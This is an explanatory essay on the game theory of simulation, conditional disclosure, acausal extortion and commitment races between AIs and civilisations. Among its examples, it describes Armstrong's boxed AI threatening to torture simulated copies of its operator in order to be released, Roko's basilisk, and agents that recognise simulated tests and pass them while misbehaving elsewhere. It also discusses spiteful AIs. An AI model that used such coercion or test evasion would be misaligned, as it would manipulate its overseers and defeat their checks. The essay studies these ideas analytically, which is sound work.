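1. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice would still lend to it after simulating it.
2. He can go further. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, the $2,000 is gone whatever she does, so she lends as long as the loan itself doesn't lose money on average. If p is the probability of cooperation, this requires 20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 0, which means p can be as low as 5/6, or about 83%.
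3. Against such a robot, Alice expects to earn nothing from the loan, and she has spent $2,000 finding this out. She therefore stops simulating.
4. If Alice never simulates, Bob has no reason to cooperate at all, and Alice walks out.

Bob would have been better off if he had been unable to randomise unpredictably. Kovařík and colleagues show that the same problem arises in every game where the simulated player moves after seeing the other's move, provided that the simulated player never picks a response that both players would want to change. In such games, learning the odds creates no equilibrium that is better for both players. The loan has this structure because Bob's robot can steal the money only after Alice has lent it.

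Simulation can still help if Alice has a safer way to lend. Suppose she can secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes and more secure banks. Each of them then earns only $10,000 if the robot cooperates, but Alice loses only $25,000 if it defects. The robot cannot tell which arrangement she has chosen. If it cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice prefers the safer arrangement, which is worse for Bob, so he does not lower the probability of cooperation any further. Trusting the robot fully then earns Alice about $5,900 on average, which is enough to pay for a simulation.

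These figures allow an equilibrium in which Bob sends the 88% robot most of the time and, 8% of the time, a robot that always defects. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise uses the safer arrangement. The simulation is worth paying for because Bob sometimes sends the robot that always defects. Alice earns about $3,400 on average and Bob about $17,200.

Simulation can also help when two players have to settle on the same project before one of them trusts the other. If they prefer different projects, Bob can send a robot that goes to Alice's favourite most of the time, and occasionally send one that goes to his own instead. Alice can find out which robot she faces by simulating it, so they end up at the same project more often.

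Unpredictability also has a benefit. If Bob generates his password from a random source Alice cannot predict, she learns only that every password is equally likely, and his savings are safe. Kovařík and colleagues show that in some games learning the odds of each action makes both players better off, while learning the exact action does not. An agent could therefore choose its secrets at random while keeping its conduct predictable, if it could convince others that it was not secretly changing the odds in its own favour.

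### Disclosure on conditions

Some secrets cannot be random, because they are facts about the agent. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, describe two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country A offers Country B a share, and B can accept or fight. A doesn't know whether B's army is strong, or which of two places is B's weak point. A would gain by attacking the right place but would lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't guess. If B lets in inspectors to assess its army, they will also discover the weak point.

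Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A strong B would win a war 70% of the time and a weak B 30% of the time (these figures are invented). If A thinks B is probably weak, it offers 0.2, which is what a weak B would expect from fighting. A strong B expects 0.6 from fighting, so it refuses. A expects only 0.2 from the war that follows, and the two countries lose 0.2 between them. If A knew that B was strong, it would offer 0.6 and keep 0.4. But inspections would also enable A to attack a weak point in B's defences, leaving B with 0.6 minus the damage. B therefore refuses inspection and goes to war.

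DiGiovanni and Clifton propose devices that commit a player to decisions, including what to disclose, that depend on the devices other players have chosen. B's device would let the inspectors in only if A's device committed A to offering 0.7 and leaving the weak point alone. A would then get 0.3 instead of 0.2, and B would get 0.7 instead of 0.6. The inspectors would still learn everything, but A would already be committed not to exploit it. The entrepreneur and the partner could also go into business this way if the entrepreneur's device ruled out touching the account.

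The simpler remedy is to disclose only what the deal needs. If B could prove the strength of its army without revealing the weak point, it would do so, and there would be no war. But partial disclosure can also leave B worse off. If everyone knows that a strong B could prove its strength, A will conclude that B is weak when it doesn't. Game theorists call this unravelling. Suppose B is weak, but A had thought it more than two-thirds likely to be strong. A would have offered 0.6 to avoid a war. Once proof is possible and B gives none, A offers only 0.2. B is 0.4 worse off because inspection was possible, even though none took place.

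DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with conditional devices, players can reach any efficient outcome (one where nobody can gain without somebody else losing) in equilibrium, as long as each player expects at least as much from it as it could secure if the others punished it. In the simplest version, each player's device discloses that player's secrets only to identical devices, and so withholds them from anyone who deviates.

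*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) replaces this exact matching with a program that simulates the other players. Cooper and colleagues note that with two players it closely resembles Oesterheld's ε-grounded program, except that it plays the action the players are aiming for where that program cooperates, and the harshest available punishment where it defects. The drawback is that the new program discloses its secrets unconditionally with probability ε. At ε = 0.01, a player who cheats can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

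Programs that read each other's code may expose private information contained in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping an agent's strategy and its private information in separate modules, so that it can reveal the strategy without the information. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies would read each other's full code and report only what their devices allow. If any copy tried to send out more, the box would delete its contents, which would kill the copies if they were conscious.

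Cryptography offers another approach. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) considers someone who commits to a set of rules without publishing them, and uses zero-knowledge proofs to convince an observer that the hidden rules have certain properties while revealing nothing else about them. A could use such a proof to show that its rules forbid an attack. Proving that B has a strong army would be harder, because that is a fact about the world and not about a set of rules.

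*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge similar problems, describing their framework as an idealised standard that no present human institution or AI system is transparent enough to meet.

### From small games to distant civilisations

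These theorems depend on strong assumptions. The first is that the simulated agent is the one that will act. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a company could share fake code, or change it after the client has run the test. A simulator that has to reconstruct a distant civilisation might also make mistakes even if no one tries to deceive it.

The agent, like Christiano's simulated aliens, must also be unable to tell a simulation from reality. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models a developer who deploys an agent only if it behaves as intended in every simulated test. An agent that misbehaves 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of passing 20 tests and a 0.5% chance of passing 50. But the tests will not catch an agent that recognises them. Kovařík and colleagues expect disguising simulations to get harder as agents become more capable and their situations more complicated.

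They also assume that only one side can simulate, and that the simulator always makes its best reply. Under these assumptions, the happiness and truth civilisations would not exchange gifts. Each side's best reply is to keep its resources whatever the other does, so the simulator has no reason to spend any on a simulation. Oesterheld's program avoids this problem because it copies what the other side does in the simulation, even when another reply would leave it better off. The trust results therefore fit cases in which one side has to make itself vulnerable first, but they are of little use for understanding an exchange of gifts.

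Applying these results to civilisations is an inference, as it is with the theorems about programs. If the analogy holds, the results about odds are probably more relevant, because a simulator that reruns a civilisation's history with small variations learns how often that civilisation would cooperate, but not what it will do in the one real case.

The company in the trust game also chose to open its code, while a civilisation that strangers model from afar hasn't chosen to be modelled. It may still be able to affect how hard it is to model. Kovařík and colleagues note that Bob could obscure his robot's design if he regarded Alice as an enemy, or make the robot easier to understand if he wanted her trust. A civilisation that didn't know whether an enemy or a potential partner was modelling it would have to make the same choice for both.

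## How would a threat of simulated punishment work?

An enemy that can model a civilisation can look for its weaknesses and can also threaten it, even if the two will never be in contact. A threat is a commitment to harm someone unless they comply, where the threatener would otherwise have no interest in doing so.

### Threats and offers

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over a trade. In each case, the two sides can do better by agreeing on a payment than by reaching no agreement. Extortion and trade differ in how they compare with the default, which is what each side would have done otherwise. Baumann suggests that an agent's default might be whatever it would do if it just pursued its own goals. A trade leaves both sides better off than the default. An extortionist threatens to make the target worse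 off than the default, usually by doing something that would also harm the extortionist.

Suppose a civilisation is running a billion suffering minds and will stop if another civilisation gives it something. If it runs them for research, the deal is a trade, though a repugnant one, because stopping means giving up something it wants. The deal is extortion if the civilisation started only because it expected to get something for stopping, but an inspector who saw only the computers could not tell this from a trade.

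A threatener might try to make its threat look like a trade by changing what it would do by default. It could alter itself to enjoy the suffering, or build a successor that does. One response is to judge the offer by what the threatener would have done if it had never expected anyone to give in. But that requires knowing the threatener's history, which a distant target can only guess.

Even among humans, it is not always clear what counts as extortion. Baumann notes that a law against ignoring people in an emergency is technically extortion if a selfish person would otherwise walk past. He thinks people accept such laws but condemn kidnappers mainly because the average person gains from the laws and loses from kidnapping.

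### A threat with numbers

In Baumann's main example, from *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would cost her $500 to press and would destroy all of Bob's money. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

Suppose Alice always presses the button if Bob refuses, and let p be the probability that he complies. Threatening him is profitable on average if 1,000p > 500(1 − p), or p > 1/3. Let q be the probability Bob assigns to Alice pressing the button if he refuses. Complying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him an average of $10,000 × q, so he saves money on average by complying if q > 1/10.

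Alice can therefore profit even if most of her threats fail. If she threatens a hundred people like Bob and 40 comply, she gains $40,000 and spends $30,000 punishing the rest. The 60 who refuse lose $600,000 between them.

The two thresholds change with the details. Baumann suggests most of the variations below, and the percentages follow from the same calculation.

| Version of the threat | Alice profits if Bob's chance of complying exceeds | Bob saves by complying if the chance that Alice acts exceeds |
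|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 10% |
| Pressing the button costs Alice $5,000 | 83% | 10% |
| Alice demands only $10 | 98% | 0.1% |
| Alice demands $9,000 | 5% | 90% |
| Bob has a button that costs Alice $2,000 and himself $1,000, and will press it if she acts | 71% | 9% |

A smaller demand makes Bob more willing to comply, but Alice then needs him to be almost certain to do so. Bob's own button barely affects his decision, but it makes the threat much less attractive to Alice. By Baumann's rule of thumb, extortion works well only if the threatener can gain more than it risks losing, the target's loss from complying is smaller than the extra loss it would suffer if the threat were carried out, and the threat hurts the target more than the threatener.

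The calculation assumes that Alice carries out her threat. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs her $500 and gains her nothing. She might still press it so that the next target takes her seriously, or she might sometimes bluff. If she presses the button after only 20% of refusals, and Bob knows this, refusing still costs him $2,000 on average, while complying costs $1,000. Alice now profits if his chance of complying exceeds 9%.

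### Removing communication

Suppose instead that Alice and Bob are in regions so far apart that no signal can pass between them. Alice can't take or receive Bob's money. She can only try to get him to do something in his own region that she values, and she can only harm things in her own region that matter to him. Simulated minds suit this purpose because she can create them wherever she has computers. This is acausal extortion, in which Alice never sends the threat but expects Bob to work out that it exists and comply.

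Bob first has to infer that someone like Alice exists, what she wants and what she will do if he refuses. He may be able to imagine many such civilisations with conflicting demands, so obeying one means defying another. Baumann considers a similar case in which several extortionists threaten the same target, each trying to outdo the others. He tentatively doubts that this works well, because the target would have to give up so much to satisfy them all that refusing becomes more attractive.

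Alice has to predict Bob's response, since nobody will tell her what he did. She also has to predict whether he has thought about her, because a threat that never occurs to him can't influence him.

Finally, Alice needs a reason to punish Bob after the fact. She has no reputation to protect, since nobody in Bob's region can see what she does. If she follows causal decision theory, she won't punish him, because punishment cannot change what he did. But the LessWrong wiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the best-known threat of this kind, explains why an agent with a different decision theory might. If Bob has an accurate model of Alice, his expectations depend on what she would really do. A policy of punishing refusals could therefore benefit her for the same reason that a policy of returning gifts could.

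It is unclear why Bob would build such a model, since he would be safer if Alice had no way to make her commitment known to him. Alice could punish anyone who refuses to look, but Bob would have to look to find that out. Baumann finds no obvious solution even if both agents can read each other's code perfectly. Alice might give up because she sees that Bob will refuse, or Bob might give in because he sees that Alice will punish him.

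Bob benefits from complying only if q is above 10%, and these conditions make that less likely. Suppose he gives a 50% chance to each of four claims: Alice exists, he has understood her demand, she can predict him, and she would punish him. If these are independent, q is about 6%, so he should refuse.

Alice could respond by threatening something worse. If Bob puts q at only 0.1%, he will comply only if avoiding the harm is worth more than $1 million to him, a hundred times the original threat. If her costs grow in proportion, punishing a refusal costs her $50,000, and she gains on average only if Bob is more than 98% likely to comply. Making the threat bigger is therefore a poor way to overcome Bob's doubt unless the harm costs her very little to produce. A civilisation with a lot of computing power might need only a small share of its resources to simulate suffering, which is one reason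 these threats worry people who study s-risks.

### Harming minds the target cares about

A threat of simulated punishment can work either because the target cares about the simulated victims or because it suspects that it is one of them.

A compassionate target is the most vulnerable to this kind of threat. A civilisation that wants nobody anywhere to suffer cares what happens on every computer in the universe, including those in Alice's region. She has no such leverage over a civilisation that cares only about its own territory. The target must also believe that the victims can suffer, so someone who thinks that simulations are never conscious has no reason to give in.

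Baumann notes that shared values can offer some protection. If Alice also dislikes suffering, punishing Bob hurts her too. Other powerful agents who share Bob's values might retaliate, but only if they can reach Alice or predict her.

### The boxed AI

A target who cares only about himself might still give in if he thinks he could be one of the victims. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong described a boxed AI that can communicate only by text with its operator, Dave, and wants him to release it. The AI says that if he refuses, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. Each copy will begin in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, it says, and it asks how sure he is that he is outside the box. The LessWrong wiki's *AI boxing (containment)* lists this threat among the more speculative ways an AI might escape.

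If there are N copies and one original, all with the same experiences, Dave might conclude that his chance of being a copy is N/(N + 1). This is 50% for one copy, 90% for nine and 99.9999% for a million. With nine copies, a selfish Dave does better to release the AI if the torture would be more than one ninth as bad for him as really releasing it.

The figure depends on the principle that someone who can't tell which of several people he is should think each equally likely. Elga defends this principle in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) with a similar story. Dr Evil, safe in a battle station on the moon, learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr Evil should think himself as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and so ought to surrender, though Elga admits that he is not entirely comfortable with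 this conclusion.

*Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson, 2005) objects that principles of this kind usually confuse risk with uncertainty. A risk has known odds, as when someone rolls a fair die. Dr Evil doesn't know the odds that he is a duplicate, and it doesn't follow from his ignorance that they are equal. The paper adds that such principles tend to produce incoherent beliefs in some paradoxical cases. *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2021) argues that Elga's derivation is circular.

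Even if Elga is right, his principle covers only someone who is confident that the duplicates exist, and Dave has only the AI's word that they do. He may doubt that it has enough computing power, or that it could learn enough about him from a text conversation to reproduce his mind. If he thinks there is a 1% chance that it has made the copies, his chance of being a copy stays below 1%, however many it claims to have made. Some philosophers prefer a rule that makes a hypothesis more probable the more observers like you would exist if it were true. On that rule, a 1% chance of a million copies makes Dave 99.99% likely to be one. The AI could then overcome almost any doubt by claiming a larger number.

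An altruistic Dave doesn't need to work out which Dave he is. All the Daves will make the same decision, so he faces the same choice in every case, between the torture of N copies and the release of a dangerous AI. The threat works on him only through his concern for the victims.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user named Roko described a threat from the future on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had founded. Roko suggested that a superintelligent AI built to carry out humanity's ideal wishes might commit itself to punishing people who had known about the risk of human extinction but had not given all their disposable income to reducing it. Fear of punishment would make people give more, which would make a good outcome more likely. Roko thought the AI would single out people who had considered this argument, because they were better able to model the AI. He meant the argument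 as a reason not to build such an AI.

The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it supposedly put people in danger. Yudkowsky replied angrily on 24 July, according to the references in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, which discusses the episode as a kind of implicit religion. He wrote that superintelligences could have a motive to carry out blackmail only if people thought about them in enough detail. He then deleted the post and banned the topic for several years.

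The ban drew far more attention to the idea, and other websites reported that LessWrong's users believed it. According to the LessWrong wiki, users generally rejected it, and the reports cited no evidence beyond the ban. In 2014 Yudkowsky said he had never thought Roko was right. He had deleted the post because he thought some variant of the idea might prove harmful and that reading about it had no benefit.

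Yudkowsky also argued that the threat failed because nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough about the future AI to give it a reason to blackmail them, even if they tried. The AI would also prefer people to believe in the punishment without using resources to carry it out, and people don't know it well enough to rule out a bluff. He did not rely alone on the obvious objection that an AI gains nothing by punishing people for what they did before it existed, because that objection presupposes causal decision theory, which he rejects.

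These objections are strong when the target is human but weaker for two advanced AIs, which Yudkowsky thought might know each other well enough to cooperate with confidence. But he saw no reason for the target of a threat to go to such trouble to make it credible.

### Using simulations to encourage good conduct

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed using simulations to deter a dangerous AI. He imagined a rogue AI that would destroy humanity to get the computing power to calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places. People would promise in advance that, if humanity ended up with a friendly AI instead, they would have it recreate the rogue AI, with the same beliefs and observations, and run the copy until it had to decide whether to attack. They would switch the copy off if it attacked and let it finish the calculation if it spared humanity. A real rogue AI that knew of the promise could not be sure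 that it wasn't one of these copies.

A participant in *How to deter a rogue AI by using your first-mover advantage*, an online discussion of the proposal, works out when such a threat would succeed. Suppose an AI that destroys humanity has a 99.9% chance of finishing its calculation if it is real and no chance if it is simulated, while an AI that spares humanity has a 99% chance either way. The AI then does better to spare humanity if it thinks there is more than about a 0.9% chance that it is in a simulation. If sparing humanity reduced its chance of finishing to 50%, that threshold would rise to about 50%.

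This is closer to an offer than a threat, although Nelson called it deterrence. If humanity wins, nobody would normally do the rogue AI's calculation, so switching off the copy leaves the AI's goal no worse off than if the copy had never been run, and finishing the calculation benefits it. Some participants in the discussion recast the plan as cooperation, with friendly and rogue AIs simulating each other and making concessions to each other's goals. One participant objected that a rogue AI could make itself unable to understand the threat before it looked at the outside world. However, the AI would then also give up the reward.

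The proposal has other weaknesses. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might not count simulated ones, and would never have enough real ones. People also cannot simulate every AI that might have arisen. One participant in the discussion replies that they could simulate a random sample, so that any given AI would think it had some chance of being included. Another suspects that so many goals are possible that this chance would always be low.

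In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson adds that people might break the promise once they were safe, or that later ethical rules might forbid them to create the copies. The AI might also ignore the plan because it treats all attempts at deterrence as coercion. Nelson's original version excused people from doing anything they considered blatantly unethical, such as hurting simulated beings, whereas Roko's AI depends on hurting people.

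A more recent idea, the karma test, would reward a simulated AI for kindness to weaker agents. The AI would have reason to be kind in case it was being tested. Critics ask how the AI could know whose welfare the testers care about, since they might value humans, octopuses or even rocks. A defender answers that it could be kind to all weaker agents, because the reachable universe has room for them. *Message to Any Future AI* takes a similar approach, arguing directly to a future AI that it is probably in a multi-level simulation that tests its benevolence towards humans.

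Rewards could also protect Dave. He could promise that, if humanity later builds a friendly AI, he will have it create a trillion copies of him in the same situation and reward every copy that refuses to release the boxed AI. If the boxed AI makes a million copies, a Dave who refuses would have only about a one in a million chance of torture. This would not reassure Dave if he considers the torture more than a million times as bad as the reward is good. It could also start a contest over who can make more copies, and if the copies are conscious, those made by the boxed AI would still suffer.

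### Would a threatener torture anyone just to prove it was willing?

In all these threats, the punishment comes only after a refusal. In an online discussion of acausal trade, one participant argued that a threatener might have reason to start earlier, since actual torture is the strongest signal that an agent is both able and willing to torture. Building the equipment would prove that the agent was able to torture but would be only weak evidence that it was willing, and having the materials would prove even less. If this is right, some victims would suffer even if every target complied.

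Another participant replied that humans would need such a demonstration because they can't read one another's minds. Advanced agents could be designed to prove what they believe and intend, and would want this ability to deal with one another. They might not need to reveal all their code. For example, AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games, has far too many parameters for anyone to read, but we know its training rewarded it only for winning, so we can be confident it would never take a bribe to lose.

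The first participant doubted that two agents of similar ability could ever understand each other this well, and pointed out that nobody has yet built an agent with both known goals and a robust design. AlphaZero's goal is also unusually simple.

Neither side has any evidence from advanced agents. But the argument for torture as a signal depends on the target being able to see it. Bob can't see anything in Alice's region, so he learns nothing from the torture of simulated minds there. He can only predict what she would do if he refused. A demonstration helps her only with targets close enough to observe it.

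Being able to prove intentions would spare the victims of such demonstrations, but it would also help the threatener. Alice could use the same kind of proof to convince a nearby target that she would carry out her threat. Because the proof would rule out a bluff, she would have to carry out the threat if the target still refused.

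## Does refusing to give in stop such threats?

A threatener gains only if its target complies. If it can predict that the target will refuse, it has no reason to make the threat, because the threat would gain it nothing and carrying it out would use up resources. A policy of refusal would then protect the target without any loss, because the target would never face a threat.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made a version of this argument in 1984. He imagined people who can see one another's dispositions. Some of them always carry out their threats, even when this harms them too, and so could enslave everyone else by threatening mutual destruction. Parfit's remedy was to become a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in, whatever the consequences. A person who carries out every threat will not threaten you if they can see that you ignore all threats.

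Parfit also described how the policy could go wrong. On a desert island, one man enslaves another by threatening to blow them both up. The victim ends his slavery by making himself a threat-ignorer. Then the first man briefly forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The victim refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse the coconut. An updateless agent would refuse for the same reason that it pays the $100 after the coin lands tails. On either view, the policy protects the victim only while the threatener remembers it.

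### How many targets have to refuse?

In the example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice gains $1,000 if Bob complies and spends $500 to destroy his $10,000 if he refuses. Suppose she faces a hundred people like Bob, cannot tell them apart and always carries out her threats. If 30 would comply, she would collect $30,000 and spend $35,000, an average loss of $50 per threat, so she would threaten nobody. If 40 would comply, she would gain an average of $100 per threat, so she would threaten all hundred and carry out 60 of the threats.

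| Targets in 100 who would comply | Alice's average result per threat | Threats she carries out | Targets' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −$50 | 0 (she makes none) | $0 |
| 40 | +$100 | 60 | $640,000 |
| 70 | +$550 | 30 | $370,000 |
| 100 | +$1,000 | 0 | $100,000 |

Punishments result from partial compliance, and Alice carries out the most when compliance is just above the threshold of one third. With 33 compliers she would lose $5 per threat, so she makes no threats. With 34 she earns $10 per threat and ruins the other 66 people. Advice to refuse can therefore do harm if too few people follow it. If it reduces the number of compliers from 90 to 50, Alice carries out 50 threats instead of 10.

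Once Alice has made her threat, each target saves $9,000 by paying. Refusal mainly protects other people, by making the next threat less profitable. Oesterheld's argument about similar agents suggests a way out. If all hundred targets reason alike, each can expect the others to choose as he does, so he is in effect choosing between everyone paying $1,000 and Alice threatening no one. (Whether distant civilisations could also agree on a joint embargo is a question about norms.)

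If punishment takes very few resources, as simulating suffering might, almost every target has to refuse in order to deter threats. If Alice could do the same damage for $10, threats would be profitable whenever more than about 1% of targets complied.

### When the threatener misjudges its targets

A threatener that knew exactly who would comply would threaten only them and never have to punish anyone. Refusers would be safe even if most others gave in.

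Suppose instead that only 10 in 100 people would comply, and that Alice predicts each person's response imperfectly. Threatening everyone would lose her an average of $350 per threat, so she would threaten only those she expects to comply. If her predictions are 80% accurate, this group contains 8 compliers and 18 refusers, and threatening them would still lose her money. At 90% accuracy, it contains 9 compliers and 9 refusers, so she earns $4,500 and punishes the 9 refusers. At 99%, she punishes about one. She punishes the most people when her predictions are just accurate enough to make threats profitable.

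Civilisations that know each other only through models might well be in that range. A refuser can protect itself by becoming easier to predict, but being open to inspection could also expose it to other dangers, such as the theft of its secrets.

### Threateners that do not respond to the policy

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it will forfeit if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. He adds that actually being irrational also works, and gives Hitler as an example.

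An irrevocable commitment is a serious problem for anyone who refuses to give in to threats. Suppose Alice has built a machine that will destroy $10,000 of Bob's money unless he pays $1,000, and she can no longer switch it off. Refusing would now leave Bob $9,000 worse off than paying. He might still refuse, because if people like him always refused, nobody would build such machines. But this policy could have deterred Alice only if she considered, before building the machine, how people like Bob would respond.

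Yudkowsky has proposed a milder policy, which he illustrates with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If you think $5 each is fair and the proposer demands $6, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to make a fair offer. You still get $4 most of the time, whereas strict refusal would get you nothing.

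Giving in only some of the time helps more when the threatener would lose more by carrying out the threat. Suppose two drivers speed towards each other, and one has committed himself not to swerve. He gets 5 if you swerve, would have got 2 from a fair arrangement, and loses 100 in a crash. Even if you swerve 97% of the time, he does worse on average than he would have under the fair arrangement. Bob can comply only a third of the time without making Alice's threat profitable, because she loses little by punishing him. If she threatens him anyway, this policy costs him $7,000 on average, compared with $10,000 if he always refuses.

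DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, objects that refusing to give in prevents conflict only if almost every powerful agent adopts this policy, or if the other side chooses its own policy as the best response to yours. The first condition would require very different agents to reach the same policy independently, perhaps before any of them was especially capable. The second is doubtful because you are trying to avoid adapting to the other side, and it may be doing the same. A threatener could expect many agents to accept a demand they cannot change, and so make its demand unconditional.

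DiGiovanni still expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he objects to treating that outcome as guaranteed. He expects it because extreme demands are risky and a wider range of agents will accept fair ones.

### Commitment races

If the side that commits first has the advantage, both sides have reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls this a commitment race, a contest in which each agent gains by binding itself before the others do, at the price of thinking less first. He argues as follows:

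1. Some agents choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than philosophers usually give the word.
2. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat itself, unless it has a reputation to protect.
3. When two of them meet, the one that has already committed itself gets its way. In the contest between drivers, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.
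4. Each therefore wants to commit itself before it learns what the other has done, since afterwards it would adapt to the other's commitment.
5. It then commits itself while it still knows little, and two agents that do this in ignorance of each other can end up with commitments that are disastrous for both.

"First" here depends on how much an agent has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that simulates a distant civilisation before settling its own policy may find a commitment there and adapt to it, even if that civilisation lives a billion years later. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining intensifies the race because others can observe an agent's thoughts. In this view, the agent cannot bluff, and the longer it thinks, the more time others have to influence it.

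Kokotajlo argues that even an advanced AI may fail to see the danger and choose a wiser commitment, because the pressure to commit comes early, before the AI is wise in all the relevant ways. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She could not bind herself to carry out the threat, but a program that can rewrite its own code might be able to.

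Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo answers that humans find it hard to commit themselves irrevocably and usually have reputations to protect, while some AI systems might have neither limitation. Humans also fight more when no authority governs them. He does not claim to be certain that commitment races are a serious problem.

In the discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky replied that these races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet a committed opponent. He would respond to a demand for $6 in the same way no matter when the other player had committed to it, so the other player would gain nothing by committing sooner. Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably cope, but was not confident that the AI systems people build would be that rational. A commenter who had worked on the problem since 2009 doubted that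 a good solution existed even in theory. Another had seen groups of people fall out permanently because they had coordinated on slightly different principles. Apart from this anecdote about humans, the dispute rests on argument.

An updateless agent can wait, think and then do what a wiser version of itself would have committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent commitments that are merely ill-considered. But two updateless agents would each still refuse to weaken its own demand on learning of the other's. They are like two drivers who choose at the same moment whether to swerve, and who crash if each expects the other to swerve.

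A target could also refuse to simulate the threatener. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent can easily resist acausal influence by not simulating the other party until it has made its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and retreated to the weaker claim that the proposed solution could stop a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster. Not simulating the other party protects an agent from its influence, but also prevents the agent from noticing when their demands are incompatible.

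Kokotajlo has since suggested that an AI could postpone thinking about hostile agents until it has a better theory of bargaining. He is fairly optimistic that AI systems would build a functioning society, as humans have. He points out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. But no government could reach a threatener in a region from which no signal ever arrives.

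### Who is the bully?

A policy of refusing threats also requires a way to recognise them. Parfit distinguished threats from warnings. When I say I will do something unless you comply, my statement is a warning if doing it would be worse for you but not for me, and a threat if doing it would be worse for both of us. A lender who says it will repossess your house if you stop paying is giving a warning, and ignoring it would be a mistake.

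The distinction does not settle who is in the wrong. A robber might vow to blow up a bank unless he gets the money, and a bank might vow to blow itself up if anyone robs it. Both vows would be threats by Parfit's definition, although the robber's is extortion and the bank's is deterrence. An agent that wants to resist the robber without condemning the bank needs some idea of what each side is entitled to.

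In Kokotajlo's example of a disastrous race, two AI systems both resolve to punish bullies. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. They meet many years later and go to war.

The disagreement can be small. Suppose two civilisations have 100 units of resources to divide, and neither gets anything without a deal. The first values its share in proportion to the number of units, and the second in proportion to the square root of that number. The Nash solution gives the first civilisation 66.7 units and the second 33.3, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 61.8 and 38.2. If each insists on the solution that favours it, their demands add up to 104.9 units, and they fight over less than 5% of the total, each regarding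 the other as a bully.

Yudkowsky has suggested a way to close such gaps. Each side starts with the outcome it considers fair, then offers a series of alternatives that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side too. If their ideas of fairness are not too far apart, they settle on an outcome between the two. This wastes a little, but neither side gains by starting with a larger demand.

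DiGiovanni doubts that both sides would agree to this procedure. He imagines a misaligned AI that is confident a friendly one will back down. The misaligned AI declines to take part because the friendly one might demand more once disagreement no longer leads to war. The friendly AI could promise not to ask for more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure, which may be hard to verify.

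### Spite

Refusal deters a threatener because it would lose something by carrying out the punishment. An agent that enjoys punishing may do so for that reason alone. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, is intrinsically motivated to stop other agents from getting what they want. It may be spiteful towards everyone, only a particular group, or only those it thinks have wronged it.

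A little spite can change Alice's decision. Suppose she values every dollar Bob loses at three cents. Destroying his $10,000 is worth $300 to her, so her net cost falls from $500 to $200, and threats are worth making if more than about 16% of targets comply, down from 33%. At five cents, her net cost is zero. Above that, she would press the button even if nobody ever paid, so she is no longer making a threat in the usual sense and a policy of refusal cannot stop her.

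Macé and colleagues describe several ways in which training could make an AI spiteful. If developers select whichever of several competing systems scores highest, harming the others is as useful as doing well. An AI that learns by imitating people may copy their vengefulness. Spite could also help an AI in negotiations, because others will concede more if they believe it is willing to accept losses in a fight. Training might not correct excessive punishments either. If every system avoids provoking a severe punishment, the punishment never happens during training, so nothing selects against its severity.

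This makes it risky to train an AI to resist threats. Developers may want it to punish some uncooperative behaviour, but they don't want it to value the punishment for its own sake, and Macé and colleagues say that good tests for telling the two apart do not yet exist. They suggest rewarding absolute rather than relative performance, replacing some zero-sum games in training and filtering vengeful examples out of the data. An AI that seemed less spiteful might get worse deals from its rivals. They expect this effect to be small and think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm, though they are unsure whether developers could shape the goals of an AI that had already escaped their control in other ways. (Surrogate goals take a different approach and try to make a carried-out threat harmless.)

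### Can people alive today be targets?

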